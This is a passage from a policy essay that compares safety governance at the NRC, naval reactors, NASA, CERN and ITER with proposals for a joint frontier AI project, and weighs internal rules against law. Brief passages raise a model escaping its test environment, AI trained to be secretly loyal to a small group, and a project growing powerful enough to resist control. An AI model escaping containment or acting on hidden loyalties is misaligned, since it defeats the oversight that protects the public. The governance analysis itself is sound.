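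After the split, an NRC engineer who thought a reactor unsafe no longer worked for people whose job was to get it built. The NRC and the Department of Energy also both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s, according to *Atomic Fission*, an official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). But many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and brought its habits with them. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

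Critics have since made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power has little reason to consider the harm from not building plants, including deaths from burning coal instead. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, but it kept the two agencies separate.

The split also left out most of the government's own nuclear weapons plants. The Department of Energy ran them and largely regulated itself. Congress created an outside board to oversee them only in 1988, after serious safety and contamination problems became known, and the board could make recommendations but not issue orders. A government-owned AI project would be closer to those plants than to a private power station.

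### The naval reactors programme

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme for more than three decades. As his career ended, President Reagan signed an executive order on 1 February 1982 that preserved much of the way Rickover had worked. Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), one director heads both the Navy's and the Energy Department's parts of the programme. The director must have technical experience of naval reactors, is appointed with the President's approval, and serves for eight years. The Secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can end the term early only if both agree.

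An eight-year term is as long as two presidential terms, so a director who delays a ship can expect to outlast many of the officials who complain. This protection is limited, because both secretaries answer to the President, who could tell them to remove the director. But the President can't cancel the arrangement alone, because Congress wrote it into law in 1984, and the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the order in force "until changed by law".

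The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the best public description of how the Navy's programme handles safety, which it compared with NASA's in its inquiry into NASA's second shuttle loss. In the Navy's programme, managers concerned with cost and schedule do not control the technical requirements. The engineers responsible for a requirement also decide whether anyone may depart from it, an arrangement the board called technical authority.

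Suppose a shipyard has fitted a valve that falls short of the specification, and replacing it would delay a submarine by three months. The submarine's manager can ask for an exception but can't grant one. The engineers responsible for the requirement must judge whether the valve is safe. The programme keeps a record of why each requirement exists, so they can see what they would give up by allowing the exception.

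The programme also makes those engineers directly responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate inspection department. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* describes this responsibility as "cradle-to-grave", from design to disposal, so the programme has to deal with the consequences of any weak design it approves. Its leaders also ask for dissenting opinions. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, management has to examine it critically itself.

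By 2003 American naval reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor years without a reactor accident. Assuming accidents happen at a constant rate, a record that long would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the rate were above about one per 1,800 reactor years. The record is good evidence that the reactors were safe, but not that the director's long term or any other single feature made them safe.

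Much of the technical detail about the Navy's reactors is secret, no outside regulator licenses the reactors on ships, and outsiders depend heavily on the Navy's own account. The number of reactor accidents also depends on what qualifies as one. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with everyone aboard. According to the Navy's inquiry, flooding had probably led the reactor to shut down, leaving the crew without the power to surface, but nobody classes the sinking as a reactor accident. Two months later, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a separate programme against flooding. A manager who wants to change a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns it and the one that verifies compliance.

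### NASA and the two shuttles

NASA also had detailed safety requirements, but the people trying to launch the shuttle could waive them. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before 1986. In response, the manager of the booster project imposed a formal constraint on launches, then regularly waived it himself. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was trying to work up to 24 a year.

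On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning because the cold might stop the boosters' seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Some of the engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

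President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by William Rogers, a former Secretary of State. It found that pressure to fly more often had contributed to the accident, and it titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". The commission also found that most safety groups at the Kennedy Space Center reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Staff cuts had weakened safety work further.

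The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA set up an office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later explained that the office's head had no direct authority and that safety staff across the agency still depended on the programmes and centres for money. NASA never centralised that funding, and Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that the agency "did not have an independent and effective safety organization".

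In 1986 NASA carried out the visible part of this reform but left out the authority and the budget, and later decisions weakened the rest without repealing it outright. From 1996 NASA transferred much of the responsibility for shuttle safety to a contractor and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. After several close calls, another review warned in 1999 that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk.

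Insulating foam had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank for 22 years. Each time a shuttle came home with repairable damage, managers had more reason to see foam as a maintenance problem. That reasoning fails for rare dangers. If foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, 50 flights in a row would still have about a 60 per cent chance of passing without disaster.

In January 2003 a large piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers decided they didn't need any. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts. The investigation board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, citing tight budgets, the schedule for building the International Space Station, and barriers that kept engineers' concerns from reaching managers. NASA already knew of a better example. According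 to its *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), a team had spent the second half of 2002 studying SUBSAFE and reported on it six weeks before the accident.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority in control of requirements and waivers, as the Navy does. According to SpaceNews, the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told a House hearing that cost and schedule pressures would return within a year or 18 months, and that when they did, safety should not depend on senior managers stepping in.

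The shuttle flew 22 more times and never had another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, it had about a two in three chance of completing 22 flights safely even if it had changed nothing.

### CERN's collider

Most of CERN's safety rules concern ordinary hazards such as radiation. Under a draft agreement that CERN (2010) put to its governing Council, CERN writes the rules, and the authorities of France and Switzerland, whose border runs through the site, certify that the rules protect people as well as national law would. The authorities can visit, but all three parties must agree on the dates and themes in advance. CERN has to report significant incidents immediately. The agreement replaced older ones with each country that covered the collider when it started in 2008.

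The Large Hadron Collider also raised the worry that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole or a new form of matter that would destroy the Earth. CERN's management commissioned a study by six authors, five of whom worked outside CERN. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) found no basis for any conceivable threat. A second group, which included several CERN physicists, updated the study in 2008.

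The main argument for the collider's safety was that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic as the collider's for billions of years, and the Earth is still here. This argument doesn't fully cover black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the planet, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might move slowly enough for gravity to trap it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked instead at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole. These stars have survived cosmic rays for a very long time, so the collider should be safe too.

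The president of CERN's Council asked for a further opinion from the Scientific Policy Committee, 20 outside scientists who advise the Council. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the five members who examined the work in detail, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. According to CERN, the full committee agreed unanimously with the findings.

CERN's management or its Council could have stopped the Large Hadron Collider. The French and Swiss governments had the right to protect their own security, including by asking CERN to suspend operation. Members of the public had much less power. Physics World reported that Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to prevent the collider from starting. A judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in September 2008, after the first beam had already circulated.

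Critics objected that CERN had judged its own machine. The outside reviewers were independent of CERN's management, but they were physicists, and their field had waited years for the results. The member states had also spent billions by 2008, and a finding of danger would have been extremely unwelcome. CERN's defenders could reply that few people except physicists were qualified to check the safety argument, and that CERN published it for anyone to challenge.

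Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a subtler criticism in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument puts the risk of disaster extremely low, the chance that the argument itself is wrong may matter more than its estimate. Suppose a safety study puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error. If the real risk given such an error is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the study's figure. Having several separate arguments, as CERN did, helps because they would all have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail.

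The reviewers were almost certainly right about the black holes. The episode cannot show whether CERN would have stopped a dangerous machine, because nobody found a danger.

### ITER and the French regulator

ITER has seven members: Euratom (the EU's nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Like other international organisations, it is immune from national courts, and French officials may not enter its premises without its consent. But it must obey the French regulator on nuclear safety, much as a French power company does.

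The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces the treaty that founded ITER, in which the members gave up part of their immunity. Article 14 requires ITER to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing and several related subjects. Euratom must agree to any ITER Council decision related to that article, so the other six members cannot outvote the host. The director-general is personally responsible for safety and for obeying the law.

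Grammatico-Vidal writes in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that ITER's immunities may not reduce its treaty duty to follow these laws, and that a separate agreement with France arranged for inspections to put that duty into practice. She also notes that industrial environmental law, not nuclear law, covered France's existing fusion machine and a larger one in England. ITER faces stricter supervision because France classes it as a nuclear installation.

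France licensed ITER's construction in 2012. The next year the regulator, then called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), set "hold points", stages that ITER could not begin without its approval. One covers the assembly of the reactor inside its outer casing. Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety, describes it in *The next step in ITER licensing* as the moment when ITER welds the first two sections of the vacuum vessel together, which ITER considers irreversible.

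ITER applied on 1 February 2021 for permission to start assembling the tokamak equipment inside the cryostat. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, refused in *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (25 January 2022). ITER expected more neutrons over the machine's life than the design allowed for, and its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe. It had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight affects the concrete slab under the reactor. The first two vessel sections also had the wrong dimensions at the edges where ITER meant to weld them. ASN urged ITER not to do anything to the faulty sections that would be hard to reverse.

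Perrier wrote a month later that the refusal had not affected the schedule. In May, ITER lowered the first section into the reactor pit without welding it, and in 2023 it had to lift the section out again for repairs. By then it had also found corrosion in the pipes that cool the thermal shields. ASN attributes the halt in work on the reactor that year to these defects, so the regulator did not cause the whole delay. An earlier ASN report had criticised "a lack of safety culture" in the way ITER handled some manufacturing faults.

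In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), counts renewed trust with the regulator among the project's main reforms. ITER now plans to demonstrate safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next. The regulator accepted this in principle but warned that ITER might build the machine and then find it could not justify the later phases. By the end of 2025, three of the nine vessel sections were in the pit, but the regulator (called ASNR since a merger that year) still had not authorised their assembly. ITER planned to apply again in 2026.

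The regulator ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026), published that April, granted ITER's request to exempt the vacuum vessel from the rules on nuclear pressure equipment. Those rules suit ordinary reactors, where the pressure of the cooling water puts the most strain on the vessel, but magnetic forces matter far more in ITER.

By the two tests for amendments, this change was mainly a correction, since the pressure rules were not written with such a machine in mind. The change may also leave ITER with less to do. The ITER Council expected it to save time and money, and ITER will now define many of the vessel's requirements itself. But ITER must base them on recognised standards, pay an approved third party to check the manufacturing, and include the requirements in its case for starting assembly. The regulator consulted the public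 first and published its reasons. A booster manager at NASA could waive a launch constraint with far less scrutiny.

### What the lasting rules had in common

The Navy and ITER organised safety in nearly opposite ways. The Navy made the programme's own engineers responsible and had no outside licensing, while ITER's members accepted a regulator that belonged to none of them, except indirectly to the host. In both cases, though, a manager who was behind schedule could not waive a safety rule that was delaying him. The AEC and NASA did not separate control of the schedule from the power to waive safety rules, and NASA's safety staff got their budgets from the people they were supposed to check.

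The burden of proof also mattered, because the side that has to prove its case usually loses when the evidence is thin. ITER had to show that its reactor wouldn't hurt anybody, and ASN withheld approval until it did. Thiokol's engineers and the team studying *Columbia*'s wing, by contrast, had to make the case for caution against managers who had already decided to go ahead.

The projects' leaders could not change the legal basis of these rules on their own. Congress would have to amend the naval programme's statute, and ITER's members would have to renegotiate a treaty or persuade France to change its law. Legal protection is not enough by itself, since the AEC's weak regulation also rested on a statute.

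Five cases are far too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are not a fair sample. The Columbia board chose the naval programme as a model because it had succeeded, and did not look for programmes with similar rules that had failed. The Soviet Union, then racing the United States, also built its naval reactors through a state programme with no domestic rival. In 1961 a cooling failure on the submarine *K-19* killed at least eight of its crew. ITER's rules have survived a long construction delay, but the machine has not yet run, so nobody knows whether they would survive pressure to keep an expensive experiment going.

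The hazards were also easier to measure than those of advanced AI. ASN could compare ITER's expected neutron dose with a number in the design, and a naval engineer can test a valve. Nobody can yet measure misalignment that way, so even an official with full power to refuse permission would have trouble knowing when to do so.

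## Designs for a joint frontier AI project, and how its rules would compare with law

Nobody has built a joint frontier AI project, so its safety rules exist only in proposals. Most of these are for a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. At NASA and ITER, much depended on who could refuse to let work continue, and whether a manager who was behind schedule could overrule them. The AI proposals range from covering this in detail to hardly covering it at all.

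### A world monopoly and a shared laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most sweeping design, a treaty creating the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training models above a computing limit, and cloud companies would block such runs. The suggested limit was 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which EU law now presumes systemic risk.

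MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to make versions it could prove safe. It would move on to slightly more capable models only after it had done so. If the proof failed, it would "stop building and wait for new evidence". This puts the burden of proof on the builders, as the French regulator did at ITER. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would judge the proof, what majority could restart the work, or what a member state could do if it disagreed. They also set aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

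*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, proposed that MAGIC also prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. The paper promised democratic oversight, but an organisation that polices its own field has a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) divides development, safety research and standard-setting among separate institutions. A Frontier AI Collaborative, probably a public-private partnership, would build or buy advanced systems and share them among countries. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER, would do safety research on models from leading developers. A governance organisation would write standards and perhaps check compliance.

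They did not say how the Collaborative would decide that a model was too dangerous to build or share, asking mainly for a clear mandate and members who understood the risks. The Safety Project would depend on companies being willing to give it access to their models. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most needed.

### European and allied projects

People use "CERN for AI" to mean several different things. One of the most detailed versions is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European institution that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The institution's managers and an expert board would draft a safety framework in line with the EU's code of practice, and a board of member governments would approve it. A second document would list in advance which advances in AI should trigger tighter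 oversight of the institution. Deciding this early makes sense, because the staff would otherwise have to redesign their own oversight during an emergency.

The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to control the institution openly because it expects them to seek influence anyway, though it also worries that they would favour programmes that help their own industries. The experts could only advise, so a government that had paid for a model could overrule those who wanted to withhold it. Whistleblower protection and public safety assessments would at least make that harder to hide.

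*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little to reach the frontier alone. It would exclude the United States and China, which by the paper's figures control about 75 and 15 per cent of the world's AI computing. The partnership would commit to responsible development and would not have to pursue short-term profits for shareholders. But it would add another competitor trying to catch up, and the founding members would have to agree on how it released its models.

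Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers CERN a poor model for a joint AI project. Hostile countries can share a particle physics laboratory because the field has few military uses, but AI is a strategic asset that they would try to steal from each other. Belfield prefers the model of the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which the United States leads, allies buy into one of three tiers, and a private contractor does much of the work. That programme became notorious for delays and overspending, and NASA's managers waived their own rules under similar pressure.

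### An Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought, a research organisation, based the design on Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global satellite communications system. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI.

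The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model, when to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether to amend the treaty. The other eight founders would share 15 per cent of the equity, law-abiding countries in general would get 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

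On these figures, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from others to deploy a model. But companies could buy some of the 23 per cent as non-voting shares. If they bought all of it and the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

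Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions either. The project would follow a "responsible scaling policy" like Anthropic's, but members would agree on its contents later. The design names no outside regulator to enforce it.

Forethought's design does include physical safeguards. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's datacentres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of every encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt one unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project, but a worried ally could also use a switch to stop a dangerous experiment. A shutdown would be harder to ignore than an ally's losing vote, although half the datacentres would be in the United States, where the government could try to disable the switches.

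### A national project with a board that can say no

Allies would have no vote if the United States took over AGI development by itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should do so, but describes safety decisions in much more detail than the other designers. In this design, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new training runs and any expansion of what the AI systems were allowed to do. The project would have to show at each checkpoint that continuing was safe. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause.

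Staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after each fixed increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Reports would start well before a model became dangerous enough to require a pause, to give the board some warning. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one.

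An employee who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and someone would have to resolve the dispute. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so the people managing the risks would not be evaluating their own work.

Because its power would come from a statute, a president could not abolish the board by order. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss expert members who blocked a training run and appoint others who would allow it.

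### Why a project without rivals might keep its rules

Suppose a single owner takes over both firms in the two-firm example. Together they earn 80 if they do the work and 68 if they skip it, so the owner does the work without any law. But if the accident loss is 3 instead of 8, the owner earns 88 by skipping it. A merger removes the fear of losing sales to a less careful rival, but it does not make the owner care about harm to the public. A government has more reason than a company to care about this harm, since its own citizens would suffer.

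Hausenloy and colleagues make a similar argument about the alignment tax, which they call a "safety tax". Keeping an AI system off the internet and limiting its computing power makes it safer but less capable and less attractive to customers. A monopoly could accept these limits and keep its customers. Forethought also expects a monopoly to have more time, since a project with a secure lead could slow down once AI began to speed up AI research. It thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable.

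A single project would also have no industry of competing developers lobbying against its rules. That would be a gain, because many duties disappeared from state bills after companies objected. But the Intelsat design would pay companies to develop the AI and let them buy a share of the profits. A contractor hoping for the next contract would still have reason to argue against delays, and could do so in private meetings with the project's managers instead of at a public hearing.

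### The case against a single project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought the overall effect of centralising Western AGI development was very unclear, and that no one should be confident it would be good. Their best guess was that it would probably do more harm than good.

They doubted that a joint project would end the race with China. Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use later to slow down. But China might centralise too, or try harder to steal American models. Stopping at the crucial moment would also be politically difficult, and teams inside the project might compete with each other.

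Their main worry was concentrated power. A centralised project could have checks and balances, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to abandon. Competing companies have a reason to offer customers good products and to expose each other's misconduct. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if a small group had trained the AI to be secretly loyal to them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If that happened, nobody could make the project obey its founding treaty.

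Hadshar and Davidson assumed that governments could fairly easily regulate the race between Western companies, though they admitted they might be wrong. The evidence so far is against that assumption. Two years later, no American statute requires developers to slow down, although the executive branch has forced one company to withdraw a model. But a government that can't regulate several companies may not run a single project well either. Hadshar and Davidson expected both good regulation and a good joint project to depend on a competent government.

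A single project would also be a single point of failure, because one mistaken judgement about safety would affect everything it built. But having several developers can be worse when any one of them could cause a disaster alone. If four developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one misses it is 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project that is equally careful. The objection to a single project is stronger for slow failures, such as a gradual loss of caution, which a competitor or a second research group might notice and correct. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety research.

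Secrecy makes such failures harder to detect. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, face prison for disclosing secrets, and sign agreements not to work on similar projects elsewhere. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a stolen model could be as dangerous as a badly designed one. But a scientist who thought a test was inadequate could not publish the objection or take it to a competitor. Without a protected way to reach someone outside the chain of command, the scientist could do little except resign.

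Better security is one of the main reasons for accepting this secrecy, but a single project might not be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more help from government, but it would attract more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure which effect would be larger.

### How Intelsat's founding terms changed

Putting safety rules in a treaty would stop a director from changing them, but the members could still do so. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how much Intelsat changed. The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. For some decisions, including contracts and launches, this fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply the 8.5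 per cent, so European members could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

A similar clause in an AI treaty would let cautious members delay a model for two months, which might be long enough to finish a test but not to solve a problem the test revealed.

Permanent agreements replaced Intelsat's interim ones in 1973, and it became a private company in 2001. The permanent agreements capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent and let members set up separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden. These changes were fairer to the allies, who had accepted the first terms partly because they could renegotiate them. In an AI project, though, letting members build separate systems would bring back the rivals the project was supposed to eliminate. The draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI is also interim, and members would have to replace it within five years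 of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Changing a law and changing an internal rule

A joint project could keep a safety rule in an internal policy or in the statute or treaty that created the project. That choice matters as much as whether a joint project or a company develops the AI.

| | Ordinary law | Project's internal policy | Project's founding statute or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
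| **Who can change it** | The legislature, usually with the executive; Congress can also displace state law | The director or governing board | The legislature, or the member states |
| **How visibly** | Mostly in public, though weak enforcement can go unnoticed | Possibly in secret | In public, though members may negotiate in private |
| **How fast** | Usually months or years | Possibly within a day | Usually years for a treaty |
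| **Who can object** | Companies, voters, campaigners, courts | The board, and staff with access to the information | Legislators or member governments |
| **How a loss is repaired** | A new bill, a court case, or a law in another state | A decision by the same leaders, or reform after an accident | A new statute or another round of negotiation |

Internal rules can sometimes respond to a new risk faster than law can. A director who learns on Monday that a model can escape its test environment can ban similar tests by Tuesday. The Illinois audit requirement will take effect about 18 months after the governor signed it. But the director can lift the ban just as quickly, as companies' revisions of their own frameworks suggest.

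Law has a clearer advantage in restoring lost safeguards. When New York removed its ban on releasing dangerous models, anyone could compare the old and new texts, and Illinois later passed a stricter law of its own. If a project's director secretly waived a test, legislators and voters would not know there was anything to fix.

### An illustrative comparison

A rule that fails less often can still give less protection if it loses more of its value when it fails. The probabilities and values here are invented for illustration.

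Suppose a law has a 15 per cent chance of being weakened each year, and a joint project's internal rule has a 5 per cent chance of being broken. The law has a 0.85^4, or 0.52, chance of surviving four years intact, and the internal rule has a 0.81 chance. Assume each gives full protection, worth 1, while intact. A weakened law keeps 60 per cent of its value because some duties and penalties remain, but an internal rule that leaders have learned to ignore keeps only 10 per cent.

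| | Law that keeps 60% when weakened | Law that keeps 80% when weakened | Project's internal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of surviving four years** | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| **Value left after a failure** | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Expected protection after four years** | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

For the first law, expected protection is 0.52 plus 60 per cent of the remaining 0.48, or 0.81. The project's rule is far more likely to survive, but its expected protection is only slightly higher, at 0.83. The law would offer more protection than the project's rule if it kept more than about 65 per cent of its value when weakened.

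The 60 per cent figure may be too generous. Someone who cared mainly about New York's ban on dangerous releases would say the law lost most of its value. The 5 per cent figure for the project may also be generous, since a foreign rival could put the project under heavy pressure. If the project's yearly risk were 10 per cent, its expected protection would fall to 0.69.

The comparison also assumes that the law and the internal rule start out equally strict. The state frontier laws mostly require disclosure, while a project's rule might require it to stop training. If a law initially offered only half as much protection, its expected protection would be about 0.40, and the project's rule would offer much more protection even at the higher risk.

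Several laws can protect against the loss of any one of them. If California, New York and Illinois each have an independent 0.48 chance of weakening their laws within four years, the chance that all three weaken them is 0.11. The real chance is probably higher, because the same companies lobby in all three states and New York has already copied California. If the three laws always weakened together, the chance would be 0.48.

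Congress could also override all three at once. If the chance of a federal ceiling is 5 per cent each year, the chance of one within four years is 19 per cent. Adding the chance that the states weaken their laws themselves brings the total chance of losing all three to 27 per cent. The harm would depend on what replaced them, since a strong federal rule could protect people better than three weak state laws.

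### A project under outside law

A joint project could have both internal rules and an outside regulator. If the project's rule and a separate law carried the risks in the example and failed independently, the chance of losing both within four years would be about 9 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the project's rule alone. But they might not fail independently, because one government might control both. A president determined to beat China could press the project to skip a test and tell the regulator to allow it.

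State laws could not easily fill the gap. Under the Supremacy Clause, states generally can't regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress consents. Moving frontier development into a federal project could therefore end much of the protection that the California, New York and Illinois laws provide, even if Congress never formally preempted them. Congress would have to decide whether those laws still applied, or create a federal regulator that did not report to the project's director.

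An international project could instead accept another country's regulator, as ITER does, or an international inspector. Belfield proposes combining the allied project with domestic regulation, an inspection agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries that refuse to take part. Withholding chips would give inspectors a way to punish violations, which they could otherwise only report. This would work less well against the United States, where several of the chip suppliers are based.

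Governments could also give a single project a narrower role. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting it carry out only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. Private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. Alternatively, several developers could continue to compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Companies could then lobby that body, but they could also report one another's violations to it.

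Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies with shareholders around the world develop AGI within rules set by government. Ordinary safety laws could still apply to these companies. The model could also be easier to start than a treaty organisation, which may matter if AGI is close. However, it would keep the commercial pressures that consolidation is meant to remove.

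*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a different order of events, in which countries first agree to limit AI development and might later relax the agreement once they have created a single global project. Other developers would remain under the original limits, and the signatories could continue to restrict the project, so they would have rules in place before it was strong enough to resist them. But the paper warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of its members. To stay in control, the members might need to keep hold of something the project could not work without, such as its chips or electricity supply.
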